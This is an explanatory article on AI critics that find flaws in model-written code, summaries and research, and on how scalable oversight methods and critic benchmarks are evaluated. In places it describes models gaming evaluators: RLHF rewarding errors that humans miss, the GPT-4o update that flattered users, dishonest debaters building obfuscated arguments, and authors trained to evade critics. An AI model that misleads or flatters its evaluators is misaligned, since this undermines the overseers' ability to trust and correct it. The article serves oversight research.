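# Training AI critics to find flaws in AI-written code, arguments and research

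## What an AI critic does and why human evaluators need one

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and states what is wrong with it. The work may be a computer program, a summary, an argument or a research paper, and is often written by another language model. Developers train language models largely on people's judgements of quality, but people overlook mistakes. A critic gives the person judging the work a list of specific claims to check.

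*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In one small example, the task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". A file in a folder named "/safedir_old" also passes this check, because the comparison ignores where a folder's name ends, an easy mistake to miss. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness, warned that symbolic links inside the safe folder can redirect to files elsewhere, and recommended a different library function, commonpath.

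An evaluator who would otherwise have approved the code can confirm the folder-name claim in a minute by trying such a path. The advice also needs checking, because `commonpath` fixes that bug by comparing whole folder names but does not follow symbolic links. A programmer who only swapped it in would still have a security hole.

The author is the model or person whose work is being criticized; in this example, the author is ChatGPT. The critic writes a critique, which usually contains several separate claims, each attached to a quoted passage. The evaluator is the person who decides how good the work is, with or without a critique.

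### What training on human approval leaves behind

The main reason for building critics is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good responses. In the reinforcement learning stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a rating, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. People cannot rate every response, so evaluators rate a sample, often by picking the better of two, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The reward model's score then serves as the training signal.

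*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a large advantage of this arrangement. The evaluator only has to recognise a good result, not know how to produce one, so the model can in principle become better at the task than the people who rate it.

Evaluators can give high ratings to flawed work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between R\*, which is what developers want (correctness, say), R-human, the rating that a hurried evaluator gives, and R-train, the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training pushes up R-train, so it removes the kinds of error that evaluators reliably notice but doesn't penalise the kinds they miss. Suppose evaluators catch nine in ten crashes but only one in ten security holes. Training then penalises a crash nine times as often as a security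 hole, and most of the errors that survive are ones evaluators don't see. This is an example of the Goodhart effect, in which a measure that tracked quality stops tracking it once work is optimised to score well on it.

It is less clear how strong the effect is in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, allowing three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. On programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious faults in the study's code. The reward model for the reading task was not given the story needed to judge the answers. The software also cut the stories so short that about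 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and moved to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent gaming of the reward disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or repair the programming task, where truncation affected roughly a third of the prompts.

The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and trial users had liked it, though some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update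 three days after release. It blamed a combination of changes, probably including the use of clicks. Users' clicks are a different signal from paid evaluators' ratings, so the episode does not show how badly those ratings go wrong.

### Checking a flaw against finding one

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge work too hard or too long for them to judge unaided. Critics are one of the simplest such methods, and they depend on the assumption that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. Jan Leike, a co-author of both the 2018 paper on reward modelling and the CriticGPT paper, argues for this assumption in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of a large code base. People miss subtle bugs when they search through the code, but they can judge much more easily whether a bug that someone points out is real.

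In one of two 2018 proposals that built on this idea, Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, described recursive reward modelling. A person first trains a model on a task simple enough for the person to judge without help. That model then helps the person evaluate a second model on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For instance, a person training a model to write research papers would use an assistant already trained to check whether the experiments were sound and accurately reported. The scheme works only if each assisting task is simpler than the task it helps to evaluate. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes at one level would grow at the next. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of this recursion.

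The other proposal was debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, observed that a claimed flaw may itself be flawed, so they had two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. They explained its appeal through complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Replace the evaluator with an efficient algorithm H and let q be the question. H working alone can solve only the problems in the class P. If a model proposes an answer x and H merely checks it, the reachable class is NP, which most computer scientists believe to be larger. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. With a critic in the picture, the question becomes

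∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which reads: is there an answer x that H still accepts after seeing any critique y? These problems form a class believed to be larger again. Debates with more turns reach further, up to PSPACE, the problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. The judge need not read much, either: *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) contains a proof that inspecting a number of bits logarithmic in the size of the input is enough.

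Irving and colleagues warned that these arguments are "analogies only". The mathematics assumes that the critic always produces the decisive critique when one exists and that the evaluator never misjudges it, but neither is guaranteed in practice.

John Wentworth raises a more basic objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy elsewhere. Anyone can write a program that halts, for example, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program does. One commenter replied that oversight needs something weaker than general verification. Proving code secure is very hard, but verifying a correct claim that it has a security hole is usually easy, and a doubter can demand a working attack. Another commenter questioned this, since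 fixing one reported problem after another never establishes that none remain. Both replies seem right. A confirmed flaw is evidence against the work, but a critique that reports no flaws is evidence in its favour only to the extent that the critic normally finds the flaws that are there.

Experiments with people give the assumption some support. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 graduates on exam questions. They answered directly, after comparing two other people's solutions, or after also reading two people's critiques of those solutions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the three conditions, with little change in time per question. Part of this gain came from pooling more people's work. When the researchers matched total effort by taking majority votes among people who had only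 compared solutions, those who also read critiques kept a lead of about four points in mathematics, almost none in the English test and none in the Chinese reading test. Each test had only 64 questions, and the participants were choosing answers, which is a looser task than confirming one stated flaw.

### Where checking stops being easy

The "/safedir" fault is on one line, and one input exposes it. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to localise or explain, a case they did not study. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an extreme version of this problem in "obfuscated arguments", where a dishonest debater builds a false argument so that the opponent can only guess which step is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

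Omissions cause a different difficulty, because a critic that comments on quoted passages has nothing to quote when something is missing. Leike and colleagues warned that if the evaluation used in training neglects one aspect of the work, optimisation can push that aspect in any direction. Some omissions are easy to confirm. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story set in the video game Minecraft, which a model summarised as taking place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game, which anyone with the story can confirm. It is much harder to confirm that a paper lacks a necessary control experiment.

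Critiques can also be hard to judge. In the same work, people comparing critiques of short-text summaries agreed with each other only about 75% of the time, no better than when they compared the summaries themselves. Saunders and colleagues add that a misleading critique of good work may be indistinguishable from a good critique of poor work. A model may also detect a problem but be unable to put it into words, so the evaluator never sees a critique of it. And sometimes checking the work is no simpler than doing it. For example, evaluating a plan for climate change raises complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

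### What people do with a critique

The most direct use of an AI critic is to help a person judge a piece of work. The critique leaves the work unchanged and is meant to make their rating more accurate. A false claim in the critique wastes the evaluator's time or leads them to abandon a correct verdict.

A model can also use a critique as instructions for revision. In the Minecraft case, the revised summary placed the medieval kingdom inside the game. Revision can improve the work without anyone learning how good it is, so McAleese and colleagues distinguish this self-correction from scalable oversight. They note that self-correction has succeeded more clearly when the model receives extra information while correcting. If the critique is wrong, the revision may introduce an error that nobody then looks for.

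Engineers can also turn critiques into a training reward, for example by lowering an answer's score when the critic finds a valid and severe flaw. Training the model that writes the answers then depends on which flaws the critic finds, so the critic's blind spots can matter as the evaluator's did. The same can happen indirectly if a reward model learns from the ratings of humans assisted by a critic. McAleese and colleagues assumed that helping evaluators catch more bugs would lead to better-trained models, because testing this directly was too expensive. They cautioned that critics might remove some human biases and add consistent new ones.

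### How an evaluator can confirm a claimed flaw

Criticisms of code are the easiest to check because an evaluator can run the code. They can test for a claimed crash or wrong output, and try the attack that a claimed security hole would allow. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that good test cases make checking quick where reading would be slow; following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Running code cannot settle every complaint about it, though, and whether a design will be hard to maintain is still a matter of opinion.

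An evaluator can check a summary against its source text for contradictions and omissions, but cannot determine from the text whether an omitted detail was important enough to include.

An argument has no such reference text to check it against. An evaluator can often tell from reading it that a conclusion does not follow, but needs outside sources to check a claim that a premise is false. Wei gives the example of an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write.

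Some flaws in research are much easier to confirm than others. A reader can confirm in minutes that a total does not match its table, but confirming that the main result would not replicate may require repeating the experiment. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing whether it benefits people would take years. Leike and colleagues were hopeful in 2018 that assessing research is often much easier than producing it, since peer reviewers do it routinely. Wentworth responds that reviewing looks easy because nobody requires reviewers to catch every problem. A commenter replied that nobody could write papers to that standard either.

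## How to score a critic on missed flaws, false alarms and nitpicks

Recall is the share of the real flaws that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its claims that are right and worth making. If a program has five bugs and a critique makes eight claims, four of which each describe a different one of those bugs, recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/8, or 50%. Missed flaws lower recall, while false alarms (claimed flaws that don't exist) and nitpicks (claims that are true but too trivial to matter) lower precision.

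Counting missed flaws and false alarms requires a complete list of the real flaws, which nobody has for most real work. Researchers therefore compute recall against reference flaws, the ones they know about in advance. A critic that finds 90% of the reference flaws may still miss most of the others. A claim that matches no reference flaw may be false, or it may identify a real flaw that the researchers didn't know about.

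### Why one overall rating misleads

McAleese and colleagues describe two hypothetical critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes two minor complaints, both true, and misses the bug. If the serious bug is the only reference flaw, the first critique has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The second has a recall of zero, and its precision is 100% if nitpicks count as correct claims and zero if they don't.

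Which critique is better depends on how it will be used. If a critique reports a serious bug but also makes a false claim, an evaluator who can run the program will discard the claim and keep the bug. The false claim does more harm if the evaluator can't check it, or if a model revises the code automatically. A single rating doesn't show whether a critique found the bug, made a false claim or did both, so McAleese and colleagues had raters answer separate questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions covered whether the critique pointed out the reference bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. Raters agreed more on the reference bug than on any other question.

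Anyone who wants a ranking still has to combine the numbers. The usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which is low if either of them is low. A more general version is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. The choice matters a good deal. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, ranked 15 commercial code reviewers by precision, by recall and by three mixtures of the two. Ten of the 15 made the top five on at least one of these lists. Greptile came second on precision, at 72.6%, and was not in the top five on F1. CodeRabbit had the best recall, at 49.9%, and was not in the top five on precision.

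### Where the reference flaws come from

If people plant errors in sound work, the researcher knows exactly what is wrong and where, but the errors are limited to those someone thought to insert. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs, which were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than bugs that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. A critic trained on inserted bugs can also specialise in them. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted ones.

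Models can plant errors far more cheaply. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had a model edit real papers by flipping a sign, altering a quoted result or reversing a conclusion. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which also uses model-planted errors, warns that the planting model and the critic may have similar tendencies, which would skew the errors towards ones that models notice easily and inflate recall. A small edit can also introduce a contradiction. In one example from Zubeldia and colleagues, the altered sentence has a 200-fold speed-up reducing a 13-hour computation to 6 minutes, but simple arithmetic gives about 4. An author who misunderstands something usually carries the misunderstanding through the whole paper, so there is no contradiction to find.

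Errors that people have already caught are real mistakes, but only of the kind people can catch. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) scores critics against human reviewers' comments on 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. A critic earns credit for repeating what a reviewer noticed and none for finding what every reviewer missed. A tool meant to help evaluators with their blind spots should be scored in nearly the opposite way.

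A flaw can also count as confirmed if the author later accepts it. In code this happens within hours or days, and Zhang and colleagues treat a suggestion as useful if the developer then changes the code to address it. But developers ignore valid suggestions when they are busy, and they may accept trivial ones because the fix is easy. For papers, acceptance takes the form of a correction or retraction. Only work that attracted scrutiny receives these, and some retractions are for fabricated data that a reader could not have detected from the text. If the notice appeared before the critic's training data was collected, the critic may simply remember that the paper was wrong.

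Experts can instead label every part of a piece of work, which avoids choosing particular flaws but is expensive. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps of 200 model-written solutions to olympiad problems, which took more than 500 hours. Outside mathematics, even careful lists stay incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also kept an expert list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Each time experts reviewed the same 50 again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign of running out. At least three independent tools also flagged each of 41 concerns that were not on the list.

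### Clean copies and the base rate

A test that uses only flawed work cannot show how a critic treats sound work. When a critic comments on an unaltered passage in a paper with planted errors, the comment may be a false alarm or may point to a mistake that was already in the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also gave each critic an unaltered copy of every paper. Complaints about that copy cannot be about planted errors, though they may still be about original mistakes.

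A complaint about a "clean" paper may still be correct, since "clean" only means that nobody added an error. In one study, a panel of models judged most of the complaints, with calculation software checking the mathematical and numerical ones. The study's own critic, Skepthical, raised 106 complaints about 15 clean astrophysics papers, and three of those complaints (2.8%) were clearly false. A critic can lower this percentage by adding safe, minor remarks, without changing the share of sound papers that receive a false alarm.

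Code that passes its tests raises the same difficulty. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed a hidden set of tests. The study does not call these flags false alarms, because tests don't cover all of a program's behaviour. However, a closer look found no clear evidence that the flags pointed to real differences from the reference behaviour.

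The false-alarm rate on sound work matters so much because most work may be sound. For example, a hypothetical critic might review 1,000 code changes and flag 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones.

| Flawed changes in 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |

The critic has the same recall and false-alarm rate in every row. An evaluator reads about three alerts for each real flaw found when 100 changes are flawed, but about thirteen when only 20 are, and will probably start to ignore them. So a fixed critic becomes less useful as authors improve. To keep its precision at 31% in the last row, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to under 4% without losing any recall. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the flaws that better authors leave behind are likely to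 be harder to find.

High precision can be just as misleading when positives are common, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the work was flawed. One automated reviewer in *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a framework for building programming benchmarks, had a precision of 92.6% even though it called 61.5% of the negative cases positive. The published rates imply that about nine in ten cases were positive, so few false positives were possible.

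### Grading severity and matching claims

Counting every flaw equally rewards a critic for finding many small ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models on code review, gives a critical finding a weight of 4, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. Suppose a code change has one critical flaw and four low-severity ones. A critic that finds only the critical flaw has an unweighted recall of 20% and a weighted recall of 67%. If it finds only the four low-severity flaws, its unweighted recall is 80% and its weighted recall is 33%.

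The weights and the grades are both matters of judgement. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT sometimes overstated the severity of the flaws it found, so a scoring scheme should not accept the critic's own grades unchecked. Severe flaws are also not necessarily easy to see. Zubeldia and colleagues graded typos as "subtle" and contradictions between a paper's methods and its results as "clear", but in the study's machine-learning papers, critics found 71% of the subtle general errors and only 45% of the clear ones.

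Scoring also requires judging whether a claim and a reference flaw are the same, because a critic rarely words a flaw as the reference does. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces the code-review benchmark MCR-Bench, compares scoring methods with human judgement using a kappa statistic, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two word-overlap measures did poorly, at 0.21 and 0.27. Asking a model to rate the quality of a critic's comment gave 0.55 to 0.60. Asking a model whether the comment covered the known defect did best, at 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

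Many benchmarks use several judges to limit the effect of any one judge's quirks. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, three models from different companies read each review alongside the list of planted errors and voted on which ones it had found. Uncertain cases went to a model that had the whole paper. The votes of any two judges correlated at 0.90 or above. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the judges had no list and had to decide whether a general complaint about a clean paper was false. The study's recall on planted errors is therefore much more reliable than any of its false-alarm rates.

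Agreement between models does not show that they are right, since they may share a mistake. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, has an even weaker safeguard, because the model that planted an error also judges whether a critic found it. The critic can make several guesses and succeeds if any one of them is correct.

Human checks of a judge's verdicts are usually small. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, one author judged every detection decision for a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the author rejected, which suggests the panel was slightly lenient. Nobody checked its verdicts on false alarms. Kumar checked 30 of the judge's labels and agreed with 25. In *CodeReviewBench*, experts agreed with the judge on 85.6% of 125 matches, but they worked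 from a list of developers' changes that the model had extracted, so they could not catch changes the model had missed.

Human labels can also go out of date. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of instruction files for coding agents, describes a claim made by two AI reviewers as a fabrication. They told a developer that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, where the human reviewer had accepted Java 21. But Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025. Both sides may well have been right, the human at the time of the review and the models at the time of the experiment.

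### Comparing critics that write different amounts

McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug. Guessing alone would produce this pattern. If each claim has an independent one-in-ten chance of hitting the reference flaw, a critique with three claims has a 27% chance of hitting it at least once, and a critique with ten claims has a 65% chance. Length also affects the rankings of real products. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, OpenAI's Codex had the lowest recall, and almost a third of its reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. But length alone is not enough, since two competitors that wrote substantial reviews still found only 3.9% and 3.2% of the issues human reviewers had raised.

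One remedy is to compare critics at equal length by asking each for the same number of claims, ordered by importance, and computing recall on the top three or five. Kumar does something similar by asking for four to six issues. Word limits are less dependable. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, asked models for photo critiques of 50 to 150 words. The models' averages ranged from 101 to 151 words, while human critics averaged 54. The researchers then added stricter limits around the human average.

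Their results also show that longer critiques do not always score higher. Adding a word limit to an otherwise identical prompt cut one model's critiques from 397 words to 135 and raised its word-overlap score, which measures similarity to human critiques, from 0.095 to 0.131. A tester therefore needs to know whether a measure favors long or short critiques before correcting for length.

The other remedy is to compare critics at the same false-alarm rate. This requires a score for how likely each piece of work is to be flawed, and a set of clean copies. The tester sets each critic's alert threshold so that, say, 5% of clean copies trigger an alert, then compares recall. Suppose critic A finds 80% of flaws with a 20% false-alarm rate, and critic B finds 60% with a 5% rate. These figures aren't enough to tell which is better. If A finds only 50% of flaws when its threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm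 rate, B is better for anyone who can't tolerate a higher rate.

Repeating this at many thresholds gives a curve for each critic. McAleese and colleagues drew a similar curve by varying how strongly their search over candidate critiques favoured length, and found that comprehensiveness and spurious claims rose together. A single point on such a curve depends on both the critic's skill and what *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls strictness, the overall tendency to accept or reject.

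### What recent benchmarks measure

Code-review benchmarks differ most in how they treat a claim that matches no reference flaw. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts every such claim as false, even if it correctly reports a defect that was in the code before flaws were planted. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports no precision, because an unmatched comment may be valid. Kumar has a judge model sort comments into confirmed, plausible and fabricated, and does not count the plausible ones as hallucinations. I would trust Kumar's approach most, but it relies heavily on the judge.

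On that scheme, no model found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. DeepSeek V3 found the most, but it fabricated about 31% of its comments. GPT-4o found 22% of the issues and fabricated 19% of its comments. The top score of 31% of issues found is hard to interpret because these are older models and Kumar had no figure for how often a second human reviewer would raise the same issues as the first.

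*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests, including clean ones where reviewers asked for no changes. A model read each discussion three times to extract the requested changes, and the researchers kept only the pull requests on which all three readings agreed. This filter makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the debatable cases that make reviewing hard.

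*CodeReviewBench* is by far the largest, with over 500,000 pull requests. More than half showed no human activity after the AI review, so its default filters discard most of the data. Its precision ranking of 11 tools agreed fairly well with the ranking from the expert list (a correlation of 0.69), but the F1 rankings did not agree (−0.05). Developers and outside experts evidently disagree about what a reviewer should catch. Most of its authors work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks, one of them Greptile.

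*Hard2Verify* tests whether a critic can tell correct steps from incorrect ones in mathematical reasoning. Pandit and colleagues average the critic's accuracy on the two groups, and also report the harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54% on the average and 18% on the harmonic mean. Those figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the incorrect ones. The weaker models typically accepted nearly every step. GPT-5 scored about 86% on both measures. A step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as incorrect, so a critic that spots one early error can get credit for many later steps.

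*RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether a model that uses it to correct a solution reaches the right answer. This rewards critiques that help in practice, but a strong model may solve the problem from scratch, which would make a poor critique look good.

Two benchmarks test whether models object to a flawed request without being asked to look for flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) covers requests for recommendations. The 11 models it tested noticed the false premise only about half the time, but when they did, they usually located it and responded reasonably. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests inputs that include images, and gives a diagnosis two points if it identifies the root cause and one if it is only relevant. Unlike plain recall, scores like these separate noticing a problem from explaining it.

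None of these benchmarks measures whether a person who reads the critique judges the work more accurately. A critic could double its recall without changing any evaluator's verdict if evaluators would have found the extra flaws anyway or did not believe the critic. The benchmarks also do not include work by authors trained to get past the critic being tested, so a high score is weak evidence of how the critic would perform once its verdicts were used to train an author.

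## Training a critic by imitation, as in OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries

The simplest way to train a critic is to collect critiques written by people and train a model to write similar ones. Saunders and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2022, two years before CriticGPT. Theirs was the first full method for training a critic. Their models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the distinction the team measured between detecting a flaw and stating it.

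The critic criticised short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a story or the duties of a ministry. Paid contractors, known as labellers, wrote more than 6,000 questions asking for such summaries of roughly 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and answered them.

### Five tasks and three rounds of data

A single model learned five tasks from the labellers' examples: writing summaries, judging whether a summary had any flaws, critiquing summaries, judging whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revising summaries with or without a critique. A separate critic might have missed flaws only because it was weaker than the model that wrote the summary. Because the same model did both, the critic should be able to find any mistake that the writer could recognise.

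Labellers needed summaries to criticise, so the researchers collected the examples in rounds. In the first round, labellers wrote questions and summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. In the second, labellers criticised and revised that model's summaries. In the third, the retrained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labellers judged which were helpful. The training data for summaries contained about 15,000 critiques, 31,000 labels for whether a summary had flaws and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

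Labellers described one flaw in each critique and rated its severity on a four-point scale from minor to critical. A summary counted as flawless if the labeller had no criticism of it, so a summary whose flaws the labeller missed went into the training data as flawless.

The training method was supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the labeller's words given the text, the question and the summary. For yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the model's probabilities as a score:

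Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no))

One score estimates whether a summary has a flaw, and another estimates whether a critique is helpful. The researchers could generate several critiques and keep the one with the highest helpfulness score.

Labellers found the model's critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model, but much less often than critiques by people. Some of the model's critiques were repetitive and trivial. For a summary that misspelled "principles" as "principals", it wrote five critiques, all about the spelling. Three gave the right correction, one advised adding an "l", and one advised adding an "a".

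### Eight critiques beside a summary

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. For each question, three labellers worked alone and three saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from a labeller answering honestly, and from the same labeller answering again with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. The texts were longer than those used in training, and labellers were told to read only as much as necessary.

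With assistance, labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

| | Unaided | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Intended flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

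The first two rows don't show that judgements became more accurate, because labellers who see eight complaints may accept some that are wrong and mistakenly lower their ratings. The misleading summaries are better evidence, because their writers had recorded the intended flaw and later checked whether other labellers had found it. One summary included the unsupported claim that Azerbaijan's interior ministry was responsible for preventing offences by judges. The unaided labeller listed two omissions but missed this flaw, while the assisted labeller adopted a model-written critique that identified it.

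The share of valid critiques barely changed, but there were more critiques overall, and the figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. Most of the extra flaws found across the experiment were minor, often omissions, though labellers also found more major and critical ones. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the intended flaws.

Labellers also found more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

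The researchers abandoned another experiment, which had a less favourable result. They asked people to choose the better of two summaries, which is closer to what RLHF requires, and used the combined judgement of five people as the right answer. Critiques written by people measurably improved the choices, but the gain from the model's critiques was within the noise. The task may have been too easy for a critic to add much. OpenAI noted in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary.

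### Larger models criticising and revising their own work

Saunders and colleagues also had five models of different capability criticise their own summaries. A more capable model's summaries have fewer obvious flaws, which makes the critic's job harder, but the critic is also more capable. Labellers found no flaws in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest models'. Larger models' self-critiques were still helpful more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which labellers had found a flaw themselves. As the models got larger, their ability to criticise improved faster than their ability to write summaries that are hard to criticise.

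The researchers saw no strong reason to think that this trend was fundamental. It was less consistent on their four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words. They also did not know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the author and the critic. This caveat is serious because reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, can reward an author for flaws that evaluators don't notice.

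Models can also be worse at critiquing their own work than that of other models. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on reasoning about sound recordings, most critics judged their own reasoning less accurately than other models' reasoning. The false assumption behind a model's error may also stop it from recognising the error.

The 2022 models could also revise their summaries. To test whether critiques helped, the researchers compared revisions that responded to a critique with revisions made without one. Small models gained little or nothing from either. The largest models improved their summaries both ways, but a critique gave an extra benefit only when the researchers generated several and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. Even that benefit may disappear if the same computation goes into revision alone, since generating eight revisions without a critique and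 keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

### Measuring the flaws that a model detects but does not state

To measure how far a model's critiques fall short of what it can detect, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities by using each of them to select answers:

1. **Generating.** The model writes one answer, whose average quality is the baseline.
2. **Discriminating.** The model writes two answers to the same question. The researchers keep the one that its yes-or-no score rates as less likely to have a flaw.
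3. **Criticising.** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe valid criticism.

This puts all three abilities on one scale, the quality of the answer that remains. One way to measure that quality is by how often people prefer the selected answer to one drawn at random from the two. Random selection scores 50%, and perfect selection scores 75%. Perfect selection can't score higher because half the time the random draw is the same answer, which counts as half a win; otherwise the better answer wins. A method that picks the better answer with probability p scores 0.25 + 0.5p. For example, if discriminating picked the better answer 80% of the time and criticising 70%, they would score 65% and 60%, a gap of 5 points.

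On summaries, models did better at discriminating than at criticising, and the gap was about the same for large models as for small ones. Results on the artificial tasks were mixed, with criticising ahead on addition and a reading test. Criticising can come out ahead because a person checks the critiques, so the model can suggest a flaw on little evidence and the person can reject it if it is wrong, whereas nobody checks the yes-or-no score. Criticising had this advantage on summaries too but still did worse. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it.

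A lasting gap means that the model's score reflects flaws that its critiques leave out, so evaluators get no warning of them. But some of the gap may not come from particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to be worse, in which case there would be no specific flaw for a critique to point out.

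### The gap in newer models

The 2022 discriminator gave its score without explanation, while current models usually write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A flaw that decides the verdict is therefore more likely to appear in the text. Recent studies mostly check whether the reasons behind correct verdicts are also correct.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments that differed in one planted flaw, and asked which was sounder, showing each pair in both orders. A model that was right in only one order might have been guessing, so a judge model read the reasoning behind the correct choice. In 85.5% of 8,781 such cases, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. The figure ranged from 73.5% to 92.6% across models.

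In this test, models that detected a flaw could usually state it. The same models chose the flawed proposal when the order was reversed, and in some of these cases they mentioned the flaw but excused it as standard practice or gave it too little weight. The 85.5% figure probably overstates how well the models critique, because comparing two versions shows a model where to look. The judge also read the model's reasoning trace along with its final answer, whereas an evaluator may see only the answer.

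Reasons were less reliable when models judged which of two chatbot responses was better. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with reasons that missed the decisive difference. On one dataset this share was 45% for a small Qwen model, 20.5% for the chat version of GPT-5 and 11.7% for its reasoning version. But reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's share from 24.9% to 29.5%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share, 5.6%, but its figure means little because it had also written the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them.

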